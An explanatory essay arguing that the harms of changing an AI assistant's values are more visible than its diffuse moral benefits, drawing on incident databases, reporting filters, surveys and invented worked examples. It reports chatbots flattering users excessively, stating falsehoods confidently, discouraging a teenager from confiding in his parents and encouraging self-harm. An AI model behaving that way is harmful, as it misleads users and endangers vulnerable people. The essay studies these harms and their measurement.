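# Why the harms of a change in an AI's values are easier to see than the benefits

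## The claim and the kind of change it concerns

Many people now ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for advice about quarrels and worries, as well as help with homework and code. The companies behind these assistants keep adjusting how they answer. Some adjustments affect only speed or layout, but others affect something closer to character, such as how readily the assistant flatters, how often it disagrees, and how it treats a quarrel when it has heard only one side. Changes to character can both harm and help people, and the harm is usually easier to see. The case of a user in crisis may reach a newspaper or a court, while a user who decides not to send a cruel message generally tells nobody. If companies decide based on the effects they can see, they will sometimes drop a change that did more good than harm, or never try it.

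### How a value change reaches users

A *value change* is a deliberate change in what an AI assistant prioritises when it responds, such as making it flatter users less or challenge them more. The term applies whether or not the assistant has an inner life. It doesn't cover new capabilities or restrictions on dangerous knowledge, which raise different questions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated public list of updates to ChatGPT, include changes to both style and values. A style change in May 2026 made one model's answers easier to read and less crowded with bullet points. In October 2025, the company updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with a section on real-world ties. The section discourages language that could deepen a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This is a value change because an assistant that follows it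 may have to give up some closeness with the user for the sake of the user's other relationships. The distinction is not sharp. For example, a February 2026 update made answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and a calmer tone could well change how an angry user sees a dispute.

A change in an AI's values often starts in a written document. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes its Model Spec to run up to three months ahead of what its models do, and most revisions come from a recurring set of inputs, the first listed being public issues and feedback. The developer then takes a model that has already learned language from a large body of text, shows it examples of good responses, and has it write new ones. Reward signals score these new responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.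 Changing what the signals reward, or how much each one counts, changes what the assistant prioritises. The developer can also make a change more quickly by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins.

Anthropic carried out a change of this kind in 2026. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a million sampled conversations sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then studied how users push back when Claude disagrees, used those patterns to build artificial relationship scenarios, and trained new models on the scenarios. One of the new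 models, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor in relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the drop, because many other things change between one model and the next.

The developer tests an updated model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, describes the process. Staff run the new model through standard sets of questions, experts spend time talking to it, and safety teams check its answers on subjects such as suicide. A small number of users then receive the new version in an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions of a product. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the results all look good, the company releases the update to everyone. The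 developer then monitors the updated model and decides whether to keep or reverse the change.

Developers can reverse a change quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of responses.

### An experiment read from reports

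In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He argues that introducing such a technology is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one, because surprises are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. He was writing about technologies such as swarm robots and Google Glass, but the description also fits a revised chatbot, since nobody knows beforehand what a little more candour will do across millions of conversations. Van de Poel also cites John Dewey's view that moral principles are hypotheses to test in new situations. Changing an AI's values is about as close as a company is likely to come to literally testing one.

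His framework lists sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments. Seven of them are meant to avoid harm, including monitoring and a willingness to adapt or stop. The main condition on benefits is that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. He asks for so little because weighing benefits against risks requires fairly accurate knowledge of both, which is missing for experimental technology. Still, a developer could satisfy most of the list by measuring harm closely and assuming the benefit without checking it.

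After an update, the developer depends largely on whatever evidence happens to arrive, whereas a laboratory experimenter decides in advance what to measure and measures it in every subject. The *visible record* is everything about a change's effects that decision-makers see without running a study: incidents, complaints, ratings, press reports and lawsuits. This record grows quickly. The analysis of social media posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found that product releases and other events on AI platforms set off surges of posts, including posts of grief over AI companions. Such posts are available much sooner than the results of a formal study, but only if people decide to write them.

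An A/B test solves part of this problem because it compares users of the new version with users of the old one, but it usually measures only approval and usage. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot reveal the counterfactual (what would have happened without the change, or without the assistant). They also do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom the person would otherwise have asked, or what the person did afterwards, such as whether they apologised after a family quarrel.

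### The claim in three steps

The *detection probability* of an effect is the chance that an effect which really occurred reaches the people who decide about the change. With that term the claim is short:

1. The harms of a value change have a higher detection probability than its moral benefits.
2. Developers decide on the basis of what they detect.
3. Their decisions therefore differ, in a predictable direction, from the ones they would make if they saw everything.

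The third step assumes that developers do not correct for the first. Someone who knew how likely harms and benefits each were to be reported could roughly estimate the true total of each by dividing the number of reports by that probability. In practice, nobody knows the probability for benefits. The direction of the bias also depends on which part of the visible record a company responds to. Complaints and lawsuits push towards caution, but ratings are also part of that record and can push towards whatever users enjoy hearing.

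Much of the reason to believe the first step is that effects take different forms. An *acute effect* is a large effect on few people that happens at an identifiable moment. A *diffuse effect* is a small effect on many people, often delayed, with no identifiable moment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why gradual effects escape notice. They lack a striking event that would draw attention. Their causes are hard to assign, because users bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to the conversation. And they are hard to measure, because someone must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a period. By contrast, an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer.

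Li and colleagues, however, are writing about harms, which complicates the claim. They worry that safety work concentrates on dramatic events and overlooks slow damage, such as a gradual loss of independent judgment. Incident data have the same weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children, from three public repositories that rely mostly on news, legal and regulatory reports. Such sources are more likely to cover acute and alarming events, so growing dependency and subtle persuasion are probably under-counted. Diffuse harms and diffuse benefits are both hard to see, and an acute benefit, such as an assistant steering a user away from suicide, may well get reported. The claim holds to the extent that moral benefits are mostly diffuse while at least some of the harms are acute.

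People have also built institutions for collecting harms, such as incident repositories, and researchers have drawn up many classifications of what can go wrong. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) found no agreed taxonomy for benefits. Someone who noticed a benefit would have few obvious places to report it.

That harms are easier to see does not imply that they are smaller or rarer than benefits, or the reverse. A value change can be as bad as its visible record suggests, or worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates how far a count can differ from the quantity of interest. In its case study, estimated incidents of harm rise between two periods, but this may not mean that conversational AI is becoming riskier, because use may have grown as well. The count therefore needs a measure of exposure beside it. A full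 account would also subtract any harm that the assistants prevented by displacing something worse. The claim also does not settle how much visible harms should count once everything is known, since there is a philosophical case for starting from complaints regardless of their share of the total.

### What counts as a moral benefit

A moral benefit here means an improvement in how a user reasons about other people or treats them, such as more fairness to someone absent from the conversation, more kindness, or more willingness to admit fault. It is different from user satisfaction or faster work, and it often goes to someone who never used the assistant.

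There is experimental evidence that an assistant's manner can shift these things. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant either a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do or a less flattering one. Participants who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, putting things right or changing their own behaviour. The flattering model's replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the results. The experiment recorded people's intentions just after the chat and did not check whether they later apologised.

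It is debatable whether more apologies are a good thing. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in the live conversations, and in an ambiguous quarrel the person who declines to apologise may be right. Someone with a controlling partner may already apologise too much, and an assistant that has heard only one side could make that worse. Standards also vary. The researchers compared AI advice with human answers that, as they point out, probably reflect American norms, and they say they are not trying to define ideal behaviour.

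AI developers also acknowledge this difficulty. OpenAI accepts that its models often work on requests where people disagree about what is moral, such as a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under its Model Spec, a response that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically is a violation. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, describes flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, and says Claude should care about people other than those it acts for. A developer can hold all of these views and still not know how hard its model should challenge a user who describes a fight with a sister. Benefits are harder to count, even when somebody looks for them, because many people would dispute that a given apology is a benefit, while few would dispute that a user's breakdown is a harm.

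### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. The developer of an assistant with 100 million users releases an update that makes it more likely to tell users that they may be in the wrong. In one month, 10 million users bring it a personal conflict. The update raises the share of them who then apologise to the other person from 30% to 32%, which makes 200,000 more apologies. It also causes serious distress to 200 of them, or one in 50,000.

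A case of serious harm has a 5% chance of reaching the developer, while a benefit has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Comparing harms with benefits requires deciding how much each counts, and here one serious harm counts as much as 100 apologies.

| | Extra apologies | Serious distress |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 200,000 | 200 |
| Detection probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected reports | 2 | 10 |
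| Weight of one case | 1 | 100 |
| Weighted total, all cases | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Weighted total, reported cases | 2 | 1,000 |

The good outweighs the bad by ten to one across all cases, but the bad outweighs the good by five hundred to one among the cases that get reported. This happens even though the reports are accurate and nobody in the example is careless or dishonest. Chance makes the imbalance slightly worse. If people report independently and the developer receives an average of two benefit reports a month, it will hear of no benefit at all in roughly one month in seven, while a month with no reports of harm would practically never occur.

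The figure of 10 million is probably too high, because fewer than one in a hundred conversations in Anthropic's sample were about relationship guidance, although a person may have many conversations in a month. A smaller figure would reduce both columns by the same proportion and leave the ratios unchanged. The exchange rate is a moral judgment that no data can supply. The table also counts every additional apology as a good one. If some were unwarranted and did neither good nor harm, the update would still do more good than harm as long as more than a tenth were warranted. If unwarranted apologies do harm, that share has to be higher.

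## How a harm becomes a recorded incident

Much of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from incident databases. Each entry describes one event and links to reports about it, mostly news stories. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, where editors check submissions from volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD compiles automatically from the news. Developers also have their own complaint forms and chat logs, but a harm has to go through most of the same steps before anyone at the company knows about it.

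### Six filters

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Suppose an assistant tells a man that he has treated his brother badly, and over the following weeks he falls into a serious depression. Somebody has to notice the depression (detection) and connect it with the assistant (attribution), although the quarrel with his brother is an obvious alternative explanation. A record of the conversation has to exist and survive (recording), which it may not if he deletes his chats. He, a relative or a lawyer has to pass the record to someone who reports it, such as a journalist (disclosure and reporting). A database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

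The overall detection probability is the product of the chances of passing each filter, where each chance applies only to the cases that passed all the earlier ones:

P(recorded) = P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(record survives, if detected and attributed) × …

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively", but they give no probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented and reproduce the 5% from the earlier example, in which a more candid assistant seriously distressed 200 people.

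| Filter | Share of remaining cases that pass | Cases left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 100 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 50 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 40 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 0.5 | 20 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 10 |
| Scope | 1 | 10 |

Even the harshest of these filters lets half the cases through, yet together they remove 95% of them. Modest differences between kinds of harm also compound across the filters. A harm that is half as likely to pass each of the first four has one sixteenth of the overall chance of being reported, or about 0.3%, so 200 cases of it would produce less than one report on average.

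The chance of passing each filter has to be conditional on passing the earlier ones, because the same advantages help at several filters. A family with a lawyer, for example, is more likely to preserve the chat and to make it public. Multiplying the average pass rates for all harms would ignore this overlap and underestimate the chance that a harm is recorded. A developer that reads the complaints it receives can learn of a case without any database, so the last two filters matter less to it than to outside researchers.

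### Which harms get through

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm is most likely to enter a database if it is acute, dramatic, new and plainly connected with AI, and if its victims are English-speaking, well-resourced and vocal. A typical case is an American chatbot that produces a shocking answer, which spreads on social media until the company has to comment. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, subtle and systemic harms are the least likely to be recorded. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the operator eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

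Incident databases leave out some harms partly because of how they define an incident. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that the event must be sudden. A gradual weakening of someone's critical thinking is not a single event, so neither database would include it even if somebody documented it perfectly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues also suspect that sensational and familiar subjects, such as deepfake impersonations, are over-reported.

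Researchers can add their own bias when they interpret an entry. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The dog might have been better off if it was in great pain, but the report didn't include enough information to tell whether the decision was a mistake. The researchers therefore assumed the worst case and coded it as a significant harm to the user. This is a reasonable precaution in a study of risk, but it means that some entries count as harms because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

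Which incidents a database records depends heavily on who is looking for them. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and 4,932 of them came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people send in an article they happened to read about an incident. The OECD monitor instead uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it treats articles that appear more than four days apart as possible separate events. It can therefore count a lawsuit that the press revisits for months as several incidents. The monitor also picks up trend pieces that describe no particular event. It held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460, and the difference in method must explain some of that gap.

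Studies that use a database inherit these quirks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor.

Even a recorded harm may have little effect on the company responsible. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a tagged public response for only 48 of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and deployed drew few or no formal responses. Tentative evidence suggests that harmed organisations get more substantial responses than harmed individuals, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. A value change in a consumer assistant mostly affects individuals, so its developer may be less likely to act on the harms that outsiders can see. However, companies may respond privately or change the product without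 saying why.

### What a raw count mixes together

The number of recorded incidents in a year depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × detection probability

The count can rise because of wider use, more dangerous conversations or more attentive journalists, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. If the probability of detecting a harm stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when one year's count is divided by the other's, so the trend in harm can be estimated even though the true total is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption but admit that it often fails, since news cycles and viral stories change how much gets reported.

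Self-driving cars show how the method works with better data. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance driven, pieced together from industry figures, rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, although anyone who saw only the number of crashes would have thought the cars were getting worse.

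### The self-harm case study

Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash report or a mileage figure. Mengesha and colleagues still tried the same method to estimate how many of the people in the United States who use conversational AI for emotional support receive responses each year that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. The figures below are from the paper's April 2026 version.

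A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching incidents and found two in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Two cases are too few for a reliable comparison, so the researchers turned to the OECD monitor, where the model found eight matches in 2024 and 55 in 2025. The model also estimated how many people each entry involved, and the totals were 9 to 17 people for 2024 and 100,000 to one million for 2025.

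Only 55 entries produced the 2025 total, so at least one must have described a very large group of people instead of a single victim. The increase, which the paper calls "explosive", therefore doesn't show that harm rose several thousandfold. A company's statement about its own users could produce such an entry. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which amounts to more than 1.2 million people. The paper cites this figure separately, as a proxy for the scale of the problem. A news story about such an announcement makes one entry in a database, just as a story about one victim does, but it can add a million people to the year's total.

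The announcement describes what users wrote, whereas the researchers asked how the assistant replied, and some of those users may have received excellent replies. The two numbers work out to a base of 800 million weekly users, more than twice the population of the United States. A company that measures such a problem and publishes the result can therefore add far more to the visible record than a company that never looked.

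The estimate of use is also rough. The researchers had no survey of emotional-support use, so they took survey data on how many Americans use ChatGPT "to learn new things" and "for entertainment", and adjusted it for ChatGPT's market share. This gave 64 million people in 2024 and 88 million in 2025, a rise of about 40%. Because estimated harm grew faster than estimated use, they classified the trend as escalating, with low to medium confidence in the harm estimate.

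Counting entries instead of people keeps a single huge estimate from dominating the result. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose by a factor of 6.9 and use by a factor of about 1.4, so recorded incidents per user rose roughly fivefold. More dangerous conversations could explain the whole increase, but so could reporting, if a bad conversation in 2025 was five times as likely to reach the news as one in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that low awareness held down the 2024 figures. The evidence is worrying enough to justify a closer look, but we can't tell from it how much each cause contributed.

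### Failures that users never mention

Incident databases record only what somebody noticed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined ordinary conversations to see how often an assistant fails without the user showing any sign of it. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They removed immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial material, then randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations.

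Three AI models tagged each turn for signals such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. It found failures in 63% of the conversations. The failures were visible in 12% of these, invisible in 79% and mixed in 9%, meaning that the user caught some problems and missed others.

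The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing with the problem unresolved. In another common pattern, the confidence trap, the assistant states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. That user believes the conversation went well and has no reason to complain.

The 79% may overstate the invisible share, because 63% of the conversations consist of a single message from the user, and a person who never writes again has no chance to object. Among longer conversations the invisible share was 50%, which is probably the fairer figure. The labels may also be wrong. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the verdicts about failure in a test sample, but both worked from the same summary of tags, which makes agreement more likely. They agreed on 86% when they read the conversations directly, though two models can agree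 because they make the same mistake.

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the assistants were much weaker. To check whether the findings still hold, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four newer models answer them. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is encouraging, although Opus 4.6 was now judging models about as capable as itself, including itself, and may have missed errors that it would also make. The finding about visibility is weak evidence because no user read the new answers, so nobody could have reacted to them.

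A failure in this study is usually an unhelpful or mistaken answer, which is much less serious than an incident. The study still bears on value changes, because a developer that waits for users to object will miss many cases where they had good reason to. Some users also give a disproportionate share of the feedback. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), by the same researchers, labels about 27,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 by how skilfully the user worked with the assistant. Its main comparison excludes two unusual groups, leaving nearly 21,000 conversations.

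| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with some failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations (calculated) | 38 | 3 |

The most skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. They also questioned answers and asked for corrections, which makes failures visible. The comparison is a little circular, because the labelling model counted refining an answer as a sign of skill and passively accepting it as a sign of a lack of skill. But a developer that learned only from visible failures would still hear roughly thirteen times as much per conversation from the most skilled group. If an update made the assistant give worse relationship advice, the people most likely to follow it without question would be among the least likely to tell the company.

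### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting can bypass some of these filters, and a few governments now require it for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, as Mengesha and colleagues summarise it, companies that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which probably include the models behind the largest assistants, must report them to the EU's AI Office. No authority has a mandate to combine these reports or share them with the public, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

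The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an EU law in force since July postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Reports about those systems may therefore be slow to arrive.

The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and neither requires companies to publish their reports. As of spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports.

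An assistant that handles family quarrels badly would seldom reach any of these thresholds. The duties all apply only after something goes wrong, and as described here, none requires a developer to provide evidence that its system helped anyone.

Even after decades of practice, drug safety reporting systems can miss most side effects. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for side effects and compared their findings with the number of official reports. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

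These figures imply detection probabilities of about 6% and 15%, so the invented 5% for serious distress is plausible. It may even be too high, since a doctor who suspects a side effect knows which drug the patient took and has somewhere to report it, while the friends of a distressed chatbot user may not know that a chatbot was involved. Drug regulators also generally require controlled trials of a drug's benefits before it goes on sale, so they don't have to rely on patients to report that it helped. A change to an assistant's values usually reaches the public without such a trial.

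## Why spread-out moral benefits leave little trace

Suppose an assistant tells a woman that she may have been unfair to her sister, and a week later she apologises. The company behind the assistant will probably never hear about it, partly because the effect is diffuse. The latest update made apologies only slightly more common, and this woman might have apologised anyway. An equally diffuse harm would be just as hard to spot. But the effect is also good, and people rarely have a reason to report good effects or anywhere to report them. A large enough study can reveal a diffuse effect, but someone first has to decide that benefits are worth looking for.

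### Effects too small to see in one person

In the invented example from the first section, a more candid assistant raises the share of users who apologise after a quarrel from 30% to 32%. Of every hundred such users, 30 would have apologised anyway and two apologise because of the update. Nobody else can tell which two, and they may not know themselves. All 32 can truthfully say that they talked to a candid assistant and then apologised. If they all wrote to thank the company, they would credit the update with sixteen times as many apologies as it caused.

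Harms are also hard to see when they are spread out. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule, so someone who reviewed a single reply would find nothing wrong with it. Over many conversations, though, the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, and the person finds it harder to consider any other. If the assistant instead brought up the other side of the story each time, the person might slowly become more trusting, and a reviewer would have no more reason to notice.

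### Why people seldom report benefits

People can win a refund, a correction or damages by complaining, but they usually gain nothing by giving praise. Courts and regulators mostly hear about injuries and failures. Every incident in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, never directly from the child involved. Litigants and regulators have little reason to report a benefit, and journalists are unlikely to cover one as small as two sisters making up after a quarrel.

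The person who benefits may also not know that an assistant was involved. The sister who receives the apology gets much of the good from it, but she never saw the conversation. Some harms are hidden in the same way. A sister whose calls go unanswered because a chatbot sided against her won't know the reason either. The problem matters more for moral benefits because they often go to someone other than the user. The harms that reach the news mostly fall on users themselves, whose families can look through their chats.

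Some users prefer to keep their chatbot conversations private. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About 62% said they turned to it because they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 53% feared judgment or misunderstanding. People who choose a chatbot to keep their troubles from people they know are unlikely to announce that it helped. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had got a chatbot's help with getting out of bed and was too embarrassed to tell people. A user who has just learned from a chatbot that a family quarrel was largely their own fault is probably embarrassed to tell people too.

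Some benefits are easier to see. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article about mental health risks, calls many of the benefits of chatbots "real and increasingly visible". It is referring to practical advice, companionship and emotional support, which users notice because they experience them directly.

### The pull of bad news

Even when people notice both a harm and a benefit, the harm may get more attention. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research from many parts of psychology and concluded that bad events affect people more than good events of the same kind and size. People are more upset about losing $50 than happy about gaining it. In one study, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. There is also no single good experience with effects as deep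 and lasting as those of trauma.

The review was broad but not systematic. It started from about a hundred replies to an email sent to social psychologists, and some of its comparisons are uneven. Lottery winners got used to their luck faster than accident victims got used to paralysis, but Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show the two events are equally large. They also accept that many good events can outweigh one bad one. One of the reviewers said in a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *‘Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things’*, that researchers had kept looking for a genuine exception without finding one. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* (2023) reports evidence of a positivity bias and may be a candidate.

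News follows the same pattern. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) summarises research across several countries, associated with the political scientist Stuart Soroka, which found that viewers have stronger physical reactions to negative news than to positive news. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analysed more than 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, a site that branded itself as a positive news outlet. In a headline of average length, one negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it by about 1%.

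These effects are real but small. The *detection ratio* is the probability of detecting a harm divided by the probability of detecting a benefit, and it was 5,000 in the invented example. Readers' slight preference for negative headlines can't produce a ratio close to that, even if editors amplify it by choosing stories they expect people to click on. If the true ratio is very large, most of the gap must arise before editors choose stories, because most benefits never become a story they could consider.

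### Acute against diffuse

A competing explanation is that acute effects are easier to see than diffuse ones, whether they are harms or benefits. On this view, benefits seem harder to see than harms only because most moral benefits happen to be diffuse. The table gives examples of an acute harm, a diffuse harm, an acute benefit and a diffuse benefit.

| | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | A 16-year-old dies by suicide after a chatbot discourages him from confiding in his parents, and the case becomes widely known. | A user on the point of attempting suicide talks to a chatbot and decides against it. Others find out only if the user tells them. |
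| Diffuse | Many users sleep a little worse and see their friends less. Researchers sometimes ask about this in surveys. | Many users apologise a little more often after quarrels. Hardly anyone asks. |

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two teenage suicides, including this one. The other three examples are hypothetical.

If the rival diagnosis were right, effects in the same row would be about equally visible. This is roughly true of the diffuse row. Neither the lost sleep nor the additional apologies would produce an incident report, although the harm is slightly easier to see because researchers already worry about it. The diagnosis fails in the acute row, because reporters can cover a suicide but not one that was prevented. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) found that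 suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the outcomes that news stories reported most often, including at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part.

Most acute harms remain hidden as well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is several hundred people in one sample, whereas the three incident repositories used in *Safe by Benchmark* yielded 1,331 incidents involving children, across all kinds of harm. The survey answers are unverified, and being told something harmful is less serious than acting on it. Still, the comparison suggests that an acute harm usually becomes public only when it ends in a death, a hospital stay or a lawsuit.

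Both causes therefore matter, and the imbalance is largest when a value change risks acute harm but offers diffuse benefits. For example, if an assistant becomes more candid, a few users may take its criticism very badly while many others become slightly fairer. If an update has only diffuse effects, such as blunter comments on people's draft emails, the visible record will contain little about its harms or benefits.

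### The suicide that did not happen

A prevented suicide is as large a benefit as an assistant could produce, and it can happen at an identifiable moment. But to everyone else, a person who decides to go on living looks the same as one who was never in danger. Relatives search the person's phone for an explanation after a death, but they usually don't know when a death has been prevented.

The best-known evidence predates today's assistants. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey also found signs of more diffuse benefits. Nearly a quarter of the students described positive changes in how they acted or thought, and one wrote of learning to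 be "more empathetic and human".

The survey had no control group, and people who believe an app saved their lives can't know what they would have done without it. Students could take part only if they had used Replika for more than a month, which left out anyone who had quickly given up on it, and the survey couldn't reach anyone who had died. Replika also referred users to a crisis line when they typed certain words, so a human counsellor may deserve some of the credit. On the other hand, 30 may be too low, because these students brought it up unprompted and others might have said the same if asked.

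Later accounts report the students' statements imprecisely. The paper's abstract says that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", which is different from preventing an attempt. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) repeats that claim and applies the 3% to Replika users in general, although the sample included only students who had used the app for over a month.

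Newer studies cover current assistants but have similar limits. In 2025, Ajmani and colleagues collected 53 written accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About 79% were satisfied with the conversation, but the respondents had chosen to answer a notice from a mental health charity, and only four described being actively suicidal at the time. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 107 people said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them when they used AI for support. Of these, 65 said the chatbot helped them stay safe often or almost every time.

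That survey also shows how much the reported benefits and harms depend on whether someone asks about them, and on what they ask. About 75% of respondents said their conversations were often or very often helpful or a relief, while 3% said they were harmful that often. In incident databases the proportions are reversed. But when asked about particular behaviours, 54% said that a chatbot had at some point encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 90% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. People with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more harm. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether chatbots made anyone safer or less safe.

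Zuromski and colleagues found no studies that followed young chatbot users over time to see how their risk of suicide changed. So nobody can say how many young lives chatbots have saved, or how many deaths they have contributed to beyond those reported in the news.

### How many people a study would need

Baumeister and colleagues mention a survey of more than 17,000 psychology articles in which negative topics outnumbered positive ones 69% to 31%. They suggest that early psychologists, who had crude measures and needed publishable results, studied bad things first because their stronger effects were easier to detect. A company that measures an update's effects has a similar reason to start with the harms.

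The difficulty of detecting a small benefit can be worked out in advance. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare a rate p₁ under the old version with a rate p₂ under the new one, each group needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. With rates of 30% and 32%, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.4276 ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,400 people per group. An effect half as large, from 30% to 31%, would need about 33,000, because the required number grows with the square of the shrinkage.

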